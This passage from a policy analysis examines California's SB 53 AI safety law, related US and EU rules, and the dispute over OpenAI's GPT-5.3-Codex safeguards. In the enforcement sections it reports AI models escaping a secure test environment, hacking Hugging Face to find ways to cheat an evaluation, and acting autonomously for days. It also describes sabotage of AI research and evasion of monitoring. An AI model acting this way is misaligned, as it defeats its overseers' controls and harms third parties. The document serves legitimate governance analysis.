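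If Larkfield had also spent $1 billion on AI development, it would need an independent compliance audit every year. It would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and send the report to federal officials and to any state attorneys general who had opted in. The Illinois law would not cover Larkfield, because its revenue is below $500 million.

Each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.

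A verifier with these powers could tell a company that its cut-off was too high or its test too easy, even if the company had followed its framework perfectly. But the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a company had met this standard, because nobody has a good way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

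The bill would also improve the compliance audits by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so a developer could not make its audit easy by promising very little. The same deadline would apply to criteria for deciding when a model has been substantially modified, which SB 53 leaves to developers.

The bill also appears designed to limit conflicts of interest. It would bar verifiers from making material misrepresentations in their reports and require Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether they were independent of the AI industry. But each developer would still choose and retain its own verifier, and losing a client would hurt a verifier that had only four or five possible clients.

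### Advice on the next steps

*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, published on 10 November 2026, advises California on putting SB 53 into practice. Its title comes from a phrase that Newsom's working group used in 2025. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify what the companies say.

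According to the study, California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The study also includes the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. That detail matters a great deal for verification, because auditors can't check whether a developer has kept a commitment that isn't in its framework.

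Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They slightly overstate how much verification the law already provides for. Under SB 53, the state receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but the law sets up no body to test models or inspect developers' records.

The study also shows that outsiders with no ties to the industry may be hard to find. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group and helped write the study, now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, now works at OpenAI. Another of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The study discloses all of these moves. They don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they suggest that independence rules will need to cover people who change jobs.

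John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, is more satisfied with disclosure. In the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

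This is a good argument against writing a 60% cut-off for biology tests into a statute, because the test would soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument against audits like those in Illinois, which check whether a developer follows its own current framework. The developer can change the framework as the technology changes, and the auditor will then check compliance with the new version.

### OpenAI's call to extend SB 53

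OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team called for developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. The team also called for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

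The company had reason for this, because a month earlier two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report on the models, because OpenAI had not deployed them.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring software and review committees, which would slow them down. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 when it argued for fewer state rules, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It has also said that its own new safeguards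 caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

The strength of this objection depends on who would have the new duties. If California imposed them only on large frontier developers, a startup would be exempt until its revenue passed $500 million, and by then it could probably afford the monitoring. If they applied to every frontier developer, Kimura's objection would be much stronger. But a small company's model can escape a test environment too, so a revenue threshold protects startups but sacrifices some safety. Kimura accepts that the rules could help OpenAI and still be necessary.

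As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, OpenAI's proposal also leaves the monitoring to developers. California could require an outside evaluator to check the monitoring records for escapes that a company missed or did not disclose. That would add to the costs Kimura describes, but a review once or twice a year would probably cost far less than the monitoring.

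## Enforcement and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Auditors, journalists or watchdog groups may discover that a developer has violated SB 53, but only California's Attorney General can sue the developer for it. The first public accusation under the law was made against OpenAI in February 2026 and depended on how to interpret a few lines of the company's framework.

### What California can punish

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* has the text of the penalty clause, under which a large frontier developer is liable if it:

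- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that doesn't comply;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident that the law requires it to report;
- fails to follow its own framework.

The penalty depends on the violation's severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. The clause has no rule for counting violations, so if Larkfield were a large developer and published a report 20 days late, the state might claim one violation or 20. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that penalties could run into the millions depending on severity and duration, which seems to assume that one lapse can count as several violations. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the cap does little to deter a company worth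 $730 billion, as OpenAI was at the time. A developer of that size would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have followed their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable, so an honest but careless statement can still violate the law.

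SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. Suppose Larkfield were a large developer that promised to test its final model, tested the six-week-old checkpoint by mistake, and then wrote that it had followed its framework. If the mistake was honest and hard to spot, Larkfield could defend the statement. But it would still have broken its framework, and SB 53 has no good-faith defence for that.

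Smaller developers must publish a transparency report and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. If Larkfield, with revenue of $400 million, published nothing or lied about its biology test, the state couldn't fine it under this clause. It might still face a claim under other laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

### The allegation against OpenAI

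OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework is OpenAI's own set of thresholds and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. By 10 February the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

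The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against a misaligned model, which might deceive its developers, hide its abilities or sabotage their research. The dispute did not concern OpenAI's measures to protect the public from hackers using the model, which included training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and introducing identity checks for some users.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said that the misalignment safeguards were required only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

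The Preparedness Framework was probably binding under SB 53 in February, since OpenAI didn't publish the document it now uses as its SB 53 framework until May. If the Preparedness Framework didn't count, OpenAI would have violated SB 53 by not publishing a framework, unless it had published another one.

### The framework and the system card

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which came out with the model.

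| Question | Preparedness Framework | System card |
|---|---|---|
| When are misalignment safeguards due? | When a model is "High" for cybersecurity and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale | When "High" cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where does autonomy come in? | In the description of one risk, and as an argument that OpenAI can make about safety | As a condition for the safeguards |
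| How does OpenAI measure autonomy? | It has yet to develop rigorous tests | It has no robust test and relies on proxies such as TerminalBench |
| How good must the safeguards be? | They must meet the "High" standard | Internal monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report |

The critics have the better reading. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules are in a table with separate columns for thresholds, risks and safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy might get around its sandboxing and monitoring.

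OpenAI can reply that each safeguard is meant for a risk in the neighbouring column. The risk that calls for misalignment safeguards depends on autonomy, so a model without autonomy doesn't pose it. Under the framework, staff should choose safeguards by first working out how the harm could plausibly happen, so it makes little sense to guard against something the model can't do.

This is a reasonable account of what OpenAI may have meant, but the framework already covers this argument. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. OpenAI is supposed to support such claims with evidence in a Safeguards Report, and an internal committee then decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI could therefore have used the model's lack of autonomy to show that it met the requirement, but it would have had to go through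 this process.

The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also slightly supports OpenAI's position. It requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is "High" in any category, so one could fairly ask why OpenAI needed it if a "High" cyber rating was enough by itself. The support is only slight because the entry has a purpose on either reading: it also applies to biology and AI self-improvement, for which the main table requires no misalignment safeguards.

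Outside readers mostly sided with the critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, also said that a "High" cyber rating "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The "probably" suggests that someone may have had some doubt about the wording before OpenAI did.

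Two other defences look weak. OpenAI might have said that its internal use was too limited to count as "large-scale", which the framework doesn't define. But the system card describes a large monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex through standard tools. OpenAI might also have said that the model never definitely reached "High", since it applied the rating as a precaution. But it wrote in the card's introduction that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards".

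That sentence could mislead someone who read only the introduction, but it probably wouldn't break the false-statement rule, because OpenAI disclosed the problem with its internal safeguards later in the same document.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack.

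Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one benchmark. The model often found a plausible way in, but it lost track of what it was doing between stages and adapted poorly when its early assumptions were wrong.

But in OpenAI's own tests on simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 tries, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

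OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to automated cyberattacks and long-range autonomy. It rated the model "High" because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. The two abilities overlap heavily, since the framework's own example of long-range autonomy is carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI therefore had little basis for ruling out long-range autonomy when it couldn't rule out automated cyberattacks.

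Apollo Research's tests raise a smaller doubt. Apollo found that the model was much better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when told to, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI made this kind of argument. However, Apollo used short tasks, so its results are weak evidence about whether the model could work alone for days.

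OpenAI may have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex was too limited to cause this kind of trouble, but it couldn't show that without a robust test. I think OpenAI probably broke its framework. A court could disagree, since SB 53 doesn't specify who should get the benefit of the doubt when a framework is unclear.

### A timely report and a vague promise

The dispute shows why timely reports matter. OpenAI published the system card on the day of release, and outsiders found a possible violation within five days. They relied heavily on OpenAI's admissions that its wording was ambiguous and its monitoring inadequate.

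SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to make these admissions. A large developer must summarise the steps it took to follow its framework, but it could do so without discussing a safeguard it believed it didn't need. Other companies may conclude from the dispute that they should disclose less. The false-statement rule discourages this only if the omission would mislead readers.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before it released the model. Instead, it explained its "intended meaning" in a system card note and promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework. If the note changed the rule rather than explained it, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework within 30 days, by 7 March. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires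 companies only to choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it.

Precise promises are much easier to enforce. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, the numerical limit would have given a prosecutor a far simpler case than the one against OpenAI.

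Gallagher also describes a possible late report by Google. On 12 February 2026 the company released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, and later said that Google had run further tests.

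A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, and if the model was above California's computing threshold, the transparency report was seven days late. The evidence is circumstantial, but Google is more likely to have missed a deadline here than Meta was with Muse Spark.

### What OpenAI did next

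Since May 2026, OpenAI has used its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and has kept its Preparedness Framework for practices beyond what the law requires.

The new document makes a similar accusation harder to bring. The second of its three cyber tiers closely follows the old "High" threshold, but OpenAI lists no required safeguards beside it. In the section on safeguards, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model and its deployment. It says most of the tiers for loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".

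Anthropic had made a similar split before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher says its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the law, defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. This is an advocate's description, but it fits the incentive SB 53 gives developers to keep their binding promises vague.

A voluntary policy can still create some legal risk. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, it could break the rule against misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But failing to follow the policy would probably no longer be a violation by itself.

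Safeguards became an issue again in July, after two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI's reading, even if correct in February, would have been little help to the company by July.

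Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston noted that the definition of this threshold also left room for dispute, because one version requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

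In August, OpenAI said it had introduced monitoring for misalignment wherever its Astra model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors can trigger a response that interrupts risky activity. In February, OpenAI was reviewing its models' internal activity only after the fact, and it admitted that this could not prevent harm. The new system is much closer to what the Midas Project thought the framework already required.

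### California's investigation and lawsuit

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. No public action over that release appears to have followed. The Midas Project couldn't bring a case itself, so no court has tested its accusation.

The Hugging Face hack got a much stronger response, although it seems to have fallen outside SB 53's duty to report safety incidents, one of the law's main requirements. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, said Newsom should have accepted the stricter one.

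In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal records, which may answer questions that a system card leaves open.

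California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

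The summary of the suit doesn't mention SB 53, so it is too early to call this the law's first court case. The accusations overlap with SB 53's rule on misleading statements, but a public nuisance claim lets the state focus on the danger that OpenAI created, without first establishing what the company promised in a framework. A win for Bonta on that claim would show that California can act against unsafe testing, but it would show little about whether SB 53's disclosure rules are enforceable. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

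### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission can also impose fines, which Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, caps at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

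The AI Office would also find a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex easier to handle. Article 55 requires signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risk, whatever their frameworks say, so officials could ask whether the safeguards were good enough without first deciding what "in conjunction with" meant. They could ask OpenAI for its evidence on long-range autonomy, request access to the model and test it themselves. Signatories must also keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, so officials could investigate old decisions.

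OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, after the EU duties had begun but six months before the Commission could enforce them.

A hack like the one on Hugging Face would probably receive more attention under the EU code than it did under SB 53's reporting rule. Signatories must review their frameworks after serious incidents and some near-misses. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

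The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not delay the Commission's powers, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The amendment also confirmed that the code creates no presumption of conformity, which made it harder for a signatory to answer such a request just by pointing to its signature. As of early December, no other use of the new powers had become public, including any fine, recall or compulsory access to a model.

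### Federal pre-emption

Congress could still override SB 53 through pre-emption, in which a valid federal law displaces conflicting state laws. Gallagher reports that on 20 March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress took that approach, developers might no longer be legally required to publish a framework, and California might be unable to punish them for breaking one.

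OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a different kind of pre-emption on 2 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the plan would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then pre-empt the states. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

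This would be much better for disclosure than the White House's proposal, because developers would keep duties like those in SB 53. But copying SB 53 into federal law would also copy its weaknesses, unless Congress set minimum standards for frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would set such standards and limit what states could add.

OpenAI has continued to support state laws in the meantime. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company on 15 July that the states were moving towards a common baseline while the federal government worked on a national standard. OpenAI's August call for a stronger SB 53 is compatible with a national standard if Congress adopts the stronger version. If Congress copied the current version and then pre-empted state laws, California could not make the change that OpenAI requested.

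None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. SB 53 remained in force, and New York and Illinois were preparing for their own laws to take effect in January.
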